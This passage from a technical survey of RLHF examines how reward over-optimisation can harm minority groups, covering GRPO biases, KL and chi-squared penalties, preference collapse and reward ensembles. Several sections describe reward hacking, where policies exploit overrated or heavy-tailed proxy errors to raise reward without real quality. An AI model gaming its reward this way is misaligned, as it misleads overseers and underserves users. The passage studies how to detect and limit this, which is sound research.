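| +0.7 | No peak | – | – | 2.00 |

If the proxy underrates route B, the minority's reward peaks earlier and at a lower value. It then falls below its starting level at λ = 2.5, compared with λ = 4.8 under an accurate proxy. Overrating route B by 0.3 delays the peak but does not change the final result, because route A still scores higher.

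An error of +0.7 puts route B first. The minority then gains throughout, while the majority's reward peaks at 1.37 and falls to 1.00. The average reward ends at 1.2, compared with a best possible average of 1.7. Scarce data makes large errors more likely but does not determine their direction, so an error on a minority's favourite answer can help that minority and leave everyone else worse off.

Correcting the error would not remove the conflict. Even with an accurate proxy, the minority still ends with 0.50, because route A has the higher average reward.

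### A wider gap and an absolute loss

As λ increases from 0 to 1.4, both groups' rewards rise, but the gap between them grows from 0.13 to 0.60. Between 1.4 and 4.8, the minority's reward falls but stays above its level under the reference policy. The minority is worse off than under the reference policy only when λ exceeds 4.8.

People may describe any of these outcomes as leaving the minority worse off, but the outcomes require different evidence. A developer needs both groups' rewards on a common scale to measure a gap between them. To detect an absolute loss, the developer only needs to ask the minority's members whether they prefer the tuned model's answers to the reference policy's.

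*Group-Sensitive Offline Contextual Bandits* (Guo, Luo and colleagues, 2025) shows how the gap between groups can widen while everyone gains. A contextual bandit is a one-step decision problem in which a policy is given some information, picks an action and receives a reward. In the offline version, the developer has only records of past decisions. The paper builds such problems from classification datasets. In one, the policy predicts from a description of a person whether they earn more than $50,000 a year, and receives a reward of 1 if correct. The recorded predictions were random.

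Training raised one group's average reward from 0.498 to 0.902 and the other's from 0.501 to 0.737, so the gap between them grew from 0.003 to 0.165. The paper labels this split as race in one table and as gender in others. Both groups gained in all ten tested combinations of dataset, grouping and type of past data, and the gap widened in nine. It shrank from 0.131 to 0.072 in the other, which involved predictions of drug use for people grouped by level of education.

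The covariance rule helps explain why both groups gained. In these datasets, a guess is either right or wrong, and the policy is given each person's group. For each person, the group's reward and the reward being maximised are therefore the same, so their covariance is the variance of that reward, which cannot be negative. The gap between the groups can still widen because the available information predicts one group's outcomes better than the other's.

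The team found the same pattern in 320,120 records of reminders to collect a prescription. The policy chose when to send each reminder, and the reward was whether the patient collected the medicine. In the historical records, 73% of women and 69% of men collected it. A policy trained to maximise the overall rate would have raised these figures to an estimated 80% and 73%, based on past records rather than a trial.

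Guo and colleagues then limited the gap by giving the lower-reward group more weight in each update whenever the gap exceeded a chosen tolerance. On the reminder data, this method produced estimated rates of 79% for women and 75% for men. On the income data, it cut the gap from 0.165 to 0.061 without lowering the average reward.

The gap between groups can also be small when every group does badly. On the drug-use data, an earlier method called RobinHood kept the gap between education groups to 0.024, but its average reward was only 0.137, lower than the roughly 0.25 earned by picking one of the four actions at random. Guo and colleagues' method reached an average reward of 0.521 with a gap of 0.033. They also warn that an update weight can become negative, in which case training actively harms the better-served group.

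The bandit results do not establish that language models behave the same way. The policies had between 2 and 12 actions, with no reference policy or KL penalty. Most importantly, the groups' preferences did not conflict. The study therefore shows that maximising average reward can widen a gap even without conflict, but not how often conflicting preferences cause an absolute loss.

### Evidence from language models

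In *EQPO*, Dai, Dai and colleagues (2025) trained language models to read medical images, using seven diagnostic datasets including X-rays and skin photographs. The reward was 1 for a correct diagnosis and 0 otherwise. Every five training steps, they measured the largest difference between demographic groups in F1, a measure of accuracy that accounts for both missed cases and false alarms. They report that fairness worsened as training with standard methods continued.

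EQPO, a proposed modification of the GRPO algorithm, divides the size of each update by the group's average reward and by the square root of its number of samples. This gives more influence to small groups and to groups the model serves badly. If one group has 100 times as many samples as another and both have the same average reward, the smaller group's share of the updates rises from 1% to 9%.

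| Model and method | Largest F1 difference between groups | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| QoQ-Med3-8B, GRPO | 0.092 | 0.301 |
| QoQ-Med3-8B, EQPO | 0.053 | 0.302 |
| MedGemma-4B, GRPO | 0.080 | 0.312 |
| MedGemma-4B, EQPO | 0.072 | 0.322 |
| MedGemma-4B, EQPO without demographic labels | 0.107 | 0.351 |

The improvement is large for one model and small for the other. When demographic labels are unavailable, EQPO infers groups from patterns in the rewards. On MedGemma-4B, this version raised average F1 the most but left a larger difference between groups than ordinary GRPO. The inferred groups may reflect how difficult a case is and not match the demographic groups the test compares.

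A correct diagnosis is correct for every group, so this experiment doesn't involve conflicting preferences either. Dai and colleagues also plotted accuracy against training steps, not preference reward against KL divergence. The Tulu 2 test in *MaxMin-RLHF* did involve conflicting preferences, and its result at a ratio of 10 to 1 suggests an absolute loss for the minority, but that result is a single point rather than a full curve.

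None of these studies plots each human group's held-out reward against KL divergence in a language model. To do this, researchers would need a separate measure of each group's preferences, taken from people whose choices did not train the proxy. They would also need to tune the same model with several KL coefficients and have each group judge the results. If the minority's reward peaked at a lower KL divergence than the average reward, the result would match the directions example. To separate conflict from estimation error, researchers would need to repeat the experiment with more comparisons while keeping each group's share the same.

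### What GRPO adds

The covariance rule describes an ideal path, and a practical algorithm can add its own bias. GRPO samples several answers to one prompt and gives each an advantage, which is its reward minus the average reward of those answers. Standard GRPO also divides this difference by the standard deviation of the rewards. Training then makes answers with positive advantages more likely. Papers on GRPO call the set of sampled answers a "group", but here it is called a "batch", and "group" refers only to people.

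Subtracting the batch average is harmless when each answer's reward depends only on that answer. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (Gao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) proves that in this case the subtraction changes the size of the expected update but not its direction.

The path still differs slightly from the ideal one. In a simple policy that stores one adjustable number per answer, each number changes in proportion to the answer's probability times its reward advantage. A group's gain is then a sum like the covariance but with each probability squared, so common answers count for more. In the directions example, the minority still gains at first and ends with 0.50.

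### Rewards that depend on the other answers

Developers who want varied or representative answers often use rewards that depend on the whole batch, such as a bonus for differing from the other answers or a penalty for repeating them. Each answer then affects the other answers' rewards as well as its own. To raise the batch's total reward, training should give both effects positive weight.

GRPO subtracts the other answers' rewards, so it counts the effect on them with the wrong sign. For a batch of K answers, Gao and colleagues show that the expected update follows:

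(effect on the answer's own reward) − (effect on the other answers' rewards) / (K − 1)

In GRPO, an answer gains when it lowers the scores of the others, which is why the paper compares GRPO to a tournament. With two answers, a bonus for being different has no effect, because both answers receive the same bonus and it cancels when GRPO subtracts one reward from the other. With four answers, the bonus keeps a third of its proper weight, and with eight, three sevenths.

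This can defeat attempts to train a distributionally pluralistic model. One suitable reward is twice an answer's share of the population minus the fraction of the other answers in the batch that repeat it. On average, this reward is highest when the policy matches the population exactly. For the earlier population with three opinions on car-free streets, the formula from Gao and colleagues implies that training would settle at these proportions:

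| Answers per batch | Broad expansion | Expansion with exemptions | Current access |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | 80% | 20% | 0% |
| 8 | 72% | 26% | 2% |
| Very large | 67% | 27% | 7% |
| Population | 50% | 30% | 20% |

The smallest opinion suffers most, even though the reward asks for all three. Larger batches help but never close the gap.

The proposed correction, Team-GRPO, credits each answer with the difference between the batch's average reward and the average the remaining answers would have had without it. In batches of two, only one answer would remain, so the method estimates the second average from the rest of the training data. For rewards based on pairs of answers, the correction needs no extra model calls.

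The team tested both methods with a 9-billion-parameter model and survey questions from many countries. The model had to answer as a randomly chosen adult from a given country would, and the target was that country's distribution of answers. After 200 training steps, they measured the squared error on 510 questions that the model had not seen:

| Method | 2 answers per batch | 4 answers per batch | 8 answers per batch |
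|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.197 | 0.197 | 0.197 |
| GRPO | 0.491 | 0.181 | 0.179 |
| Team-GRPO | 0.081 | 0.074 | 0.077 |

With two answers per batch, GRPO made the model much less representative than it was before training. On 97% of the test items, at least 90% of its samples gave the same answer, so people with less common opinions were worse represented than they had been. The algorithm was the cause, since Team-GRPO used the same reward without this effect. With larger batches, GRPO slightly improved on the untrained model, so most of its remaining shortfall was improvement it failed to make.

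These were multiple-choice questions with a known target distribution, which open-ended requests seldom have. In a test with open-ended prompts and batches of two, GRPO cut the number of distinct answers among ten samples from 4.33 to 2.65, while Team-GRPO raised it to 4.56. However, the first sampled answer scored lower for quality with Team-GRPO (8.51) than with GRPO (9.04).

Developers can sometimes get the same result by increasing the weight of the diversity bonus. The weight must be multiplied by 3 for batches of four and by 7/3 for batches of eight, but no factor works for batches of two. Increasing the weight also fails when the reward multiplies quality by distance from the other answers. The problem does not arise for rewards that score each answer alone, such as Fu, Son and Bogunovic's reward for covering several perspectives within one answer.

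### Dividing by the spread of rewards

GRPO's division by the standard deviation affects ordinary rewards too. Wang, Peters and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment*, argue that it favours dominant preferences. In their example, an answer either satisfies a user or does not, and it succeeds with probability ρ. The average size of an answer's advantage is then about:

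2√(ρ(1 − ρ))

A group's influence per prompt is 1.00 if its answers succeed 50% of the time and 0.60 if they succeed 10% or 90% of the time. This influence depends on the success rate, not on the group's size, so a small group with a 50% success rate would have more influence per prompt than a large group with a 90% rate.

P-GRPO replaces the batch's mean and standard deviation with running statistics for a cluster of users with similar preferences. The example does not show why this should help, because if every prompt in a cluster has the same success rate, the cluster's running statistics give the same values of 0.60 and 1.00.

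GRPO and P-GRPO differ when prompts within a cluster vary in difficulty, because GRPO divides by a different standard deviation for each prompt, while P-GRPO uses one for the whole cluster. They also differ when every answer in a batch fails, which happens in 43% of batches of eight at a success rate of 10%. GRPO then gives every answer an advantage of zero, while P-GRPO still gives them negative advantages.

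The team tested P-GRPO on predicting which film a user would watch next. They sorted users into ten clusters by age, gender and occupation, and included this information in the prompt.

| Method | Accuracy | Difference between best and worst cluster |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 71.9% | 12.5 points |
| GRPO with separate normalisation for each cluster in the current training batch | 73.7% | 11.2 points |
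| Variational preference learning, which infers hidden preferences | 75.3% | 23.2 points |
| P-GRPO | 75.7% | 11.3 points |

P-GRPO improved accuracy by a statistically significant 3.8 points but reduced the difference between clusters by only 1.2 points. Variational preference learning was nearly as accurate as P-GRPO but almost doubled the difference, another case of a better average with a wider gap. P-GRPO also depends on meaningful clusters, since its benefit disappeared when Wang and colleagues assigned users to clusters at random.

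*Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines a related effect in mathematics training. The analysis covers only batches that contain both right and wrong answers, and it uses the advantage before any division by the standard deviation. For a prompt with a 10% success rate and a batch of eight, a correct answer receives an average advantage of 0.79, compared with 0.90 if the algorithm knew the true success rate. Yang and colleagues point out that the average error is zero when batches with all right or all wrong answers are included. Their correction uses a running record of accuracy to give hard prompts more weight, and it improved results on five mathematics benchmarks. They did not compare groups of people, so any benefit for a minority with a low success rate is untested.

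All these corrections change how training uses a reward, but not which answer gets the highest reward. In the directions example, route A has the highest proxy score whatever the batch size or normalisation. Unless the prompt shows who needs a step-free route or the developer changes the reward, a strongly optimised model will still give everyone route A, which has stairs.

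## What a KL penalty does and does not protect

In the directions example, the minority was best off at about 0.4 nats but ended up worse off than under the reference policy. A developer can avoid the later losses by optimising less, usually with a KL penalty.

### How the penalty limits damage

The main argument for the penalty is that it works even when nobody knows where the reward is wrong. Suppose the reference policy gives a certain bad answer once in a thousand times. To give it with a higher probability q, a policy needs a KL divergence of at least:

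q · log(q / 0.001) + (1 − q) · log((1 − q) / 0.999)

If the KL divergence is at most 0.1 nats, the answer's share can therefore reach only about 4%, and at most 1 nat allows only 22%, however much the reward model overrates it.

Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, gives a similar limit for average quality. If a group's reward lies between 0 and 1, its average can change by at most √(KL/2), which is 0.22 at 0.1 nats and 0.71 at 1 nat. This limit does not depend on the proxy reward, so it covers losses from both estimation error and the pooling gap. It also applies to gains, so a policy that stays close enough to the reference policy to avoid large losses cannot improve much either.

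Developers usually set the KL coefficient β, though, and β controls the KL divergence only indirectly. Take the earlier example of the rare, extremely long answer, which has a quality of −2 but a proxy score of 8. The exact solution for the KL-penalised policy gives:

| β | KL (nats) | Share of extremely long answers | Average gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.07 | 0.7% | 0.23 |
| 2 | 0.35 | 4% | 0.40 |
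| 1 | 3.40 | 52% | −0.57 |
| 0.5 | 6.85 | 99% | −1.98 |

Halving β from 2 to 1 makes the KL divergence almost ten times as large, and the bad answer goes from an occasional output to the most common one. As a rule of thumb, an overrated answer starts to dominate the outputs when its extra reward exceeds β · log(1/p), where p is its probability under the reference policy. Here p is one in a thousand, so the threshold is 6.9β. A developer who sets β without monitoring the KL divergence might not notice the jump.

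### Better answers or only earlier stopping

Gao and colleagues trained a 1.2-billion-parameter policy with several KL coefficients and found that the penalty did not change the gold reward at a given KL divergence from the reference policy. A stronger penalty only made the policy settle at an earlier point on the same curve of gold reward against KL divergence, so stopping an unpenalised run at that point would have produced the same gold reward.

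The penalty raised the proxy reward at a given KL divergence, as theory predicts. The exact solution to the penalised objective has the highest proxy reward of any policy at the same divergence. But the gold reward did not rise with it, so the extra proxy reward was error. Gao and colleagues therefore used no KL penalty in their other reinforcement-learning experiments.

They warn that this result may be particularly sensitive to training settings. The algorithm they used, PPO, also has an implicit penalty, which keeps each update close to a recent version of the policy and so slows the drift away from the reference policy. This seemed to cause less over-optimisation than the explicit penalty, and they do not know why. The experiment therefore shows that a second penalty added little to PPO, but it does not show that penalties never help.

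In the later DPO experiments by Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, the KL coefficient built into DPO's loss also did not prevent over-optimisation.

Collecting new comparisons during training could change the curve itself. Gao and colleagues calculated the benefit from their formula for reinforcement learning, R(d) = d(α − β log d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence and β is a fitted constant, not the KL coefficient. Suppose a developer divides the distance d into k equal stages and trains a new reward model on new comparisons before each one. Each stage then adds (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)), and the total is:

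d(α − β log d) + β · d · log k

The second term is the improvement over a single stage. The calculation assumes that distances add up across stages and that α and β stay the same. It must fail if the stages become too short, and Gao and colleagues did not test it. Even if it holds, new comparisons from the same mix of people would leave the pooling gap in place.

### Errors with heavy tails

The penalty trades proxy reward against KL divergence, which works only if large gains in proxy reward require a large divergence. This is true when errors in the proxy reward are normally distributed, but it can fail when they have a heavy tail, which makes very large errors more common. A distribution has a heavy tail if the probability of a value above t shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of t.

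Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that when the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, a policy can achieve an arbitrarily high proxy reward without being any better than the reference policy. Suppose the error exceeds t with probability 1/t³ for any t of at least 1. A policy could usually answer as the reference policy does but, with probability 1/t, give an answer whose error exceeds t. Those answers have an average error of 1.5t, so the proxy reward rises by about 1.5 whatever the value of t.

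| t | Share of answers replaced | Gain in proxy reward | KL (nats) | Chi-squared divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 1.5 | 0.082 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 1.5 | 0.013 | 1,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 1.5 | 0.002 | 10,000 |

If the errors were normal with the same variance, the same gain would require a KL divergence of 1.5 nats. Here the required divergence shrinks towards zero, so no value of β makes the penalty outweigh the gain. Almost all the answers are the same as before, so the gold reward hardly changes and users are not much worse off. But the proxy reward has risen without any improvement in quality.

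Kwa and colleagues also show that if errors have light tails and are independent of quality, loosening the penalty can raise the gold reward without limit. Their measurements of existing reward models were consistent with light tails. Real scores are also finite for answers of limited length, so the extreme case in the table is an idealisation. However, the earlier example shows that a single large error can cause a fall even when every score is finite. An overall measurement could also miss large errors that occur only on a small group's requests.

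### Chi-squared regularisation

One alternative is to measure distance differently. The chi-squared divergence, in the last column of the table above, is the average of (π(y)/π_ref(y) − 1)² over the reference policy's answers. Squaring the ratio makes it very expensive to give a rare answer much more often. It also leads to a simple guarantee, which follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality:

change in average error ≤ (standard deviation of the error) × √(chi-squared divergence)

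If the error has a finite standard deviation over the reference policy's answers, limiting the chi-squared divergence also limits how far optimisation can exploit the error, even if it has a heavy tail.

With a penalty of β/2 times the chi-squared divergence, the best policy is:

π(y) = π_ref(y) · max{0, 1 + (r(y) − c)/β}

The constant c makes the probabilities add up to one. An answer's probability grows linearly with its reward, whereas under a KL penalty it grows exponentially. At β = 1, the extremely long answer would make up less than 1% of the output, compared with 52% under the KL penalty. The two coefficients are on different scales, so these figures mainly show the difference between linear and exponential growth.

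The penalty also holds back good answers that the reference policy rarely gives. Suppose a small group wants an answer that the reference policy gives 1% of the time, and the reward correctly scores it 3 points above every other answer. At β = 1, that answer's share can rise to 17% under a KL penalty but only 4% under a chi-squared penalty. Stronger protection against errors can therefore also limit improvements for a group that the reference policy serves badly.

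Huang and colleagues used this idea in 2024 in a variant of DPO called χ²PO. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) explains that, with enough data, χ²PO does nearly as well as any policy whose answers the dataset covers well. Standard DPO has a comparable guarantee only if the dataset covers every policy it could learn, because otherwise it can learn to favour an overrated answer that nobody compared with others.

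χ²PO's guarantee assumes that the compared answers came from the reference policy. Barla and colleagues note that this is often untrue. The answers in UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset, came from a pool of models that included GPT-4, and a developer who tunes a smaller model on them cannot see the probabilities that GPT-4 assigned. The guarantee also assumes a single true reward. A dataset may cover an answer with thousands of comparisons, none of them from the group that cares most about it.

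### The reference policy's leanings

Any penalty on distance from the reference policy favours what that policy already does. Tuning multiplies the reference policy's odds by a factor that depends only on the reward difference and β. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) shows that this can distort the outcome even when the reward represents people's preferences perfectly, so the distortion is separate from both estimation error and the pooling gap.

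Suppose most users want answer A, and the reference policy gives it 90% of the time. The annotators, unlike the users, choose answer B 60% of the time. At β = 1, the odds in favour of A fall from 9 to 9 × 40/60 = 6, so the tuned policy still gives A 86% of the time. At β = 0.1, the odds are multiplied by 40/60 ten times, and A's share falls to 14%.

| Training | Share of answer A |
|---|---|
| Reference policy | 90% |
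| KL penalty, β = 1 | 86% |
| KL penalty, β = 0.1 | 14% |
| Chi-squared penalty, β = 1 | 86% |
| Chi-squared penalty, β = 0.1 | 54% |
| Share of annotators' choices for A | 40% |

In this case, a strong penalty protects the majority of users from an unrepresentative set of annotators. With the same numbers, the penalty would protect a minority if only a small group wanted A, but would hold back an improvement for a small group that wanted B. The penalty preserves the reference policy's leanings whichever group they favour.

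Tuning β does not solve this. Setting β to 0.156 would bring A's share to 40% here, but on another prompt with the same reward difference and a balanced reference policy, it would reduce A's share to 7%. When annotators are evenly split, the two rewards are equal, so the tuned policy keeps the reference policy's proportions at every value of β.

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* gives an idea of what those proportions can look like. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) asked 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India to choose between answers to everyday requests. The answers expressed different values, such as traditional or secular ones. The researchers then had 21 language models answer the same requests and used GPT-4o to classify their answers. People's preferences varied widely within every country, but the models' English answers almost all leaned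 towards secular values and self-expression. They matched only 41% of people's preferences.

Averaged across models, only 15% of sets of four sampled answers included a traditional answer, so between 4% and 15% of individual answers were traditional. Suppose a reference policy gives the traditional answer 4% of the time and the secular one 96%. For the tuned policy to give both equally often, 96% of annotators' choices would have to favour the traditional answer at β = 1, but only 58% at β = 0.1.

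These 21 models had already gone through post-training, so a model that has only learned to imitate example answers may not share their leanings. Those leanings matter most to a developer who uses a finished model as the reference for further tuning. The leaning was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models moved towards traditional values.

Zhang and colleagues got more varied answers by asking one model for four responses that represent diverse values. The share of sets of four that included a traditional answer rose from 15% to 60%. All four alignment methods they tested, including DPO and GRPO, learned people's differing values better from data collected this way. A developer could also train the reference policy on such answers before optimising the reward, so that the KL penalty would preserve a wider range of views, but the experiment did not test this.

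### Preference collapse and preference matching

When the reference policy almost never gives a particular answer, the preferences of people who favour it can have almost no effect on the tuned model. Xiao and colleagues call this preference collapse. To see how often a model strongly favours one answer over another, they drew pairs of answers from two open models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, and compared the probabilities within each pair. One answer was often vastly more probable than the other, while the reward model's preferences were much more balanced.

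This finding compares two particular texts, and a text's probability depends heavily on its length. Each additional word multiplies the text's probability by a number below one, so a long answer is usually far less probable than a short one. Xiao and colleagues suspect that length explains much of the imbalance. A model can also express the same opinion in thousands of ways. Extreme odds between two texts therefore do not show that the model rarely expresses one of the opinions. To find out whether it does, researchers would have to add up the probabilities of all the texts that express that opinion.

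To remove the reference policy's influence, the team replaced the KL penalty with a bonus for varied output:

maximise E[r(x, y) − log π(y | x)]

The average of −log π(y | x) is the policy's entropy, which is higher when the policy spreads its answers more evenly. Let π_match be the policy that gives each answer with probability proportional to exp(r). Because log π_match equals r minus a constant, the objective equals that constant minus KL(π ‖ π_match), so it is highest when π equals π_match. In the example above, the policy would give answer A 40% of the time, regardless of the reference policy. Xiao and colleagues prove that, among penalties and bonuses that depend on an answer's probability, only −log π(y | x) makes π_match the best policy, apart from added terms that do not change which policy is best. Replacing KL divergence with another member of the same family, such as chi-squared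 divergence, does not produce this match.

Preference matching worked badly when applied directly to language, because most possible strings of words are meaningless and the entropy bonus also rewards spreading probability over those. Perplexity is lower when a model's text is more predictable to the model itself, which generally indicates more natural text. For OPT-1.3B, it was 2,344 with preference matching, compared with about 7 under standard RLHF.

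Their solution applies the entropy bonus only where the reference policy's probability is above a threshold α, and keeps a KL penalty elsewhere. The thresholds they tested, from 0.1 to 0.5, presumably apply to individual tokens, since a complete answer has a far lower probability. They measured how far the tuned model's preferences between pairs of answers diverged from those of the reward model:

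| Model and setting | Divergence, standard RLHF | Divergence, preference matching | Perplexity, standard RLHF | Perplexity, preference matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, β = 1, α = 0.3 | 2.23 | 1.57 | 4.82 | 5.64 |
| OPT-1.3B, β = 0.1, α = 0.5 | 1.16 | 0.68 | 6.81 | 7.08 |

The divergence fell by about 30% for Llama-2-7B and 41% for OPT-1.3B, while perplexity rose slightly. The tuned models also wrote answers about twice as long, so some of the change may come from length rather than opinion. In the Llama-2 comparison, the standard model had hardly moved from the reference policy, with a measured KL divergence of only 0.01, so its poor score mainly reflects the reference policy. In both comparisons, a large mismatch remained after preference matching.

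The threshold also brings back some of the reference policy's influence. If the reference policy assigns low probability to a group's way of writing, the ordinary KL penalty still applies to much of that writing.

Matching preferences over texts also differs from matching the share of people who hold each opinion. Suppose 60% of choices favour the argument for car-free streets over any argument against them. If there is one good way to write the argument for and three equally good ways to write the argument against, preference matching gives the four texts weights of 60, 40, 40 and 40. The policy then argues against car-free streets two thirds of the time. Preference matching also uses the reward as it is, so it reproduces any pooling gap. Xiao and colleagues suggest combining it with several reward models, but did not test this.

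### One budget for several groups

Groups can reach their best outcome at different KL divergences, so a limit that suits one group can be too loose or too tight for another. Researchers can still ask how far the groups can drift apart within a given limit. In their paper on FARO, the method that constrains differences in a reward model's accuracy, Choi and colleagues give this bound:

disparity after tuning ≤ disparity under the reference policy + √(2 · KL)

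Disparity here means the largest difference between groups in the rate of some outcome, such as receiving a satisfactory answer. The bound follows from Pinsker's inequality, which limits the change in each group's rate to √(KL/2). In the worst case, one group's rate rises by that amount and another's falls by it, so the difference between them changes by 2√(KL/2) = √(2 · KL).

| KL (nats) | Largest possible increase in disparity |
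|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.14 |
| 0.05 | 0.32 |
| 0.1 | 0.45 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 |

A difference between two rates cannot exceed 1, so the bound is uninformative above 0.5 nats, or above 0.32 nats if the reference policy already has a disparity of 0.2. Best-of-4 selection, a very mild form of optimisation, reaches 0.64 nats.

Even at a small KL divergence, the bound can be far above the actual growth in the gap between groups. In the directions example, with rewards rescaled from 0–2 to 0–1, the gap grows by 0.24 at 0.40 nats, while the bound is 0.89. The reference policy's own disparity can also remain in full under the bound. Choi and colleagues point out that a large β preserves the reference policy's bias along with its abilities.

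The KL divergence in the bound must also be measured on each group's own prompts, because a low average over all prompts can hide a large change for a small group. Suppose 5% of prompts come from a minority whose members get a satisfactory answer half the time. After tuning, they never get one, and nothing changes for anybody else. The KL divergence on the minority's prompts is at least log 2, or 0.69 nats, but the average over all prompts can be as low as 0.035. With that average, the formula would give a maximum increase in disparity of 0.26, but the actual increase is 0.50.

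A single β makes such uneven changes likely. When proxy rewards follow a normal distribution, the exact solution moves the policy by Var(r)/(2β²) nats on a prompt, where Var(r) is the variance of the proxy reward over the reference policy's answers. Suppose that quality has a variance of 1 for both groups, but the reward model's error has a variance of 0.25 for the majority and 4 for the minority. At β = 1, training produces:

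| Group | KL on its prompts (nats) | Gain in proxy reward | Gain in gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 0.63 | 1.25 | 1.00 |
| Minority | 2.50 | 5.00 | 1.00 |

The policy changes four times as much for the minority, although both groups gain equally. This uses up much more of any safety margin for the minority and moves its answers further from those on which the reward model was reliable. Scarce data can also have the opposite effect. If a reward model gives all of a group's answers nearly the same score, the policy hardly changes on that group's prompts, and the group gains little.

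Researchers have chosen the KL coefficient, β, in different ways in published experiments. Gao and colleagues mostly set it to zero, while Xiao and colleagues tried 0.1, 0.5 and 1. Choi and colleagues found that values between 0.03 and 0.1 gave Google's Gemma-2-2b the best balance between accuracy on a test of stereotyped answers and differences between groups. None of these values transfers directly to another project, because multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect as dividing β by ten. The tests also did not measure how much each group liked the tuned model's answers, which a developer would need to know to choose a coefficient on a minority's behalf.

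A developer can measure the KL divergence separately on each group's prompts and use a larger β where the reward is less reliable. The objective treats each prompt separately, so β can vary between them. This works for requests that mainly one group makes, such as the parents' questions about a child's reading difficulty. It does not help when both groups send the same prompt, as in the directions example. Both groups get the same policy, and stopping at 0.4 nats, the minority's peak, leaves the majority with an average reward of 1.48 instead of a possible 2.00.

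## What reward ensembles and pessimism do and do not correct

A KL penalty discourages every change to the policy, whether the reward behind it is right or wrong. A reward ensemble is more selective. The developer trains several reward models, and if they disagree about an answer, at least one of them must be wrong. The developer can then give that answer a reward below its average score, which researchers call pessimism. Ensembles can reduce only the estimation error that differs between the models.

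### Three ways to combine the scores

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three rules for combining the scores r₁, …, r_k that k reward models give to an answer:

mean: (r₁ + … + r_k) / k

minimum: the lowest of r₁, …, r_k

variance-penalised: mean − λ · (variance of r₁, …, r_k)

Here λ sets the weight of the variance penalty. Suppose four models score an answer at 2 and a fifth scores it at −1. The mean is 1.4, the minimum is −1, and with λ = 0.5 the variance-penalised score is 0.68. If all five models score a second answer at 1, it scores 1 under all three rules. The first answer therefore ranks higher under the mean but lower under the minimum and the variance-penalised score.

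These rules need the models' scores to share a zero point, but Bradley–Terry rewards don't have one. If one model's scores for a prompt are all 5 points lower than the others', the minimum is always that model's score. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, fixed this by adding a small term to the training loss that pulls the sum of the rewards for the two responses in each pair towards zero.

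All three rules are related. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive them from one formula:

effective reward = −c · log(average of exp(−r/c))

The average is over the possible rewards of an answer, such as the ensemble's scores. The formula gives the worst average reward that an imaginary adversary could produce by shifting probability towards low scores, at a cost of c per nat of KL divergence. A very large c gives the mean, and a c close to zero gives the minimum. If the possible rewards follow a normal distribution, the result is exactly the mean minus the variance divided by 2c. For the five scores above:

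| c | Effective reward, exact | Mean minus variance/(2c) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.32 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 0.43 | 0.68 |
| 0.1 | −0.84 | −5.80 |

In the last row, the variance penalty gives a score far below any ensemble member's. Hahami and colleagues suggest setting c equal to the KL coefficient β, so that stronger optimisation brings more caution. They also note that a variance estimated from five models has a relative error of about 71%. Their paper is purely theoretical.

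Hahami and colleagues use a Bayesian argument to derive a version of the formula with both signs reversed, which raises the reward of uncertain answers. Uncertainty alone therefore does not justify pessimism; the case for it is that optimisation favours overrated answers.

### The experiments of 2023

Coste and colleagues used the gold-model design from Gao, Schulman and Hilton. A 7-billion-parameter gold model labelled pairs of answers to 46,000 prompts, and the team trained proxies of 7 million to 1.3 billion parameters on those labels. The five models in each ensemble were trained on the same data and differed only in their random seed, which set the starting weights of the final layer and the order of the data. In a second version of the data, the team flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between annotators.

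With 44-million-parameter proxy reward models, the team ran best-of-n selection up to n = 12,500, or 8.4 nats of KL divergence. Compared with the average single model, ensembles raised the final gold reward by up to about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with flipped ones. Taking the ensemble's minimum score or penalising variance showed no over-optimisation in either case, but averaging the scores did when labels were flipped.

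With PPO, the two pessimistic rules alone reduced over-optimisation but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty to them with a coefficient of 0.01 eliminated it with almost no loss of gold reward. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which noticeably lowered the gold reward. When PPO maximised the models' mean score with flipped labels, the variance between their scores grew about 2.5-fold during training, but it grew only about 20% under the variance penalty. Without the penalty, the policy had moved towards answers on which the models disagreed.

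Eisenstein and colleagues reached a more cautious conclusion using human preference data. They pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes, up to 3 billion parameters, and fine-tuned each one into five reward models per task. The reward models were about equally accurate on ordinary test data, with a standard deviation of at most 1.2 percentage points. But when two reward models with different pretraining scored the same 16 summaries or assistant replies, their top-scoring answers differed more than half the time.

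The table shows how often the selected summary beat one from the unoptimised policy, using the largest reward models and the mean rule:

| Reward used for selection | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Single model (average) | 85.3% |
| Five models with the same pretraining but different fine-tuning seeds | 87.3% |
| Five models with different pretraining seeds | 90.0% |

The judge was a larger reward model trained on the same preference data, so it may have shared some of the smaller models' errors. Evaluation with PaLM 2, which was not trained on that data, showed more over-optimisation in the reinforcement-learning runs. The rule for combining the ensemble's scores made little difference, though the mean was usually best or close to it and the minimum was generally worse than the alternatives.

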